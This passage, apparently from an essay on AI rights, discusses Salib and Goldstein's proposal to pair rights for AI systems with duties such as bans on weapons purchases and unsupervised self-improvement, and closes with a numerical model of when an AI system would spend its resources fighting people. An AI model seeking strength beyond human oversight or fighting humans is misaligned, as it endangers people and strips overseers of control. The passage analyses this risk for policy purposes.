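The wealth AI systems gained from trade could also make them more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the risk if a moderately powerful system used them to become so strong that it had nothing to fear from war or gain from trade. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight, and require AI systems to report how they use their computing power. Because an illegal gain in strength may harm nobody at first, the penalty would have to match how useful the gain was to the system. Fines and the loss of a licence can deter an AI system only if it owns property.

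The model supports their caution. If output is exposed and people and an AI system have 100 units between them at m = 1, the AI system spends everything it has on fighting as long as it owns no more than 25 units. Up to that point, each extra unit it owns adds one unit to its forces.
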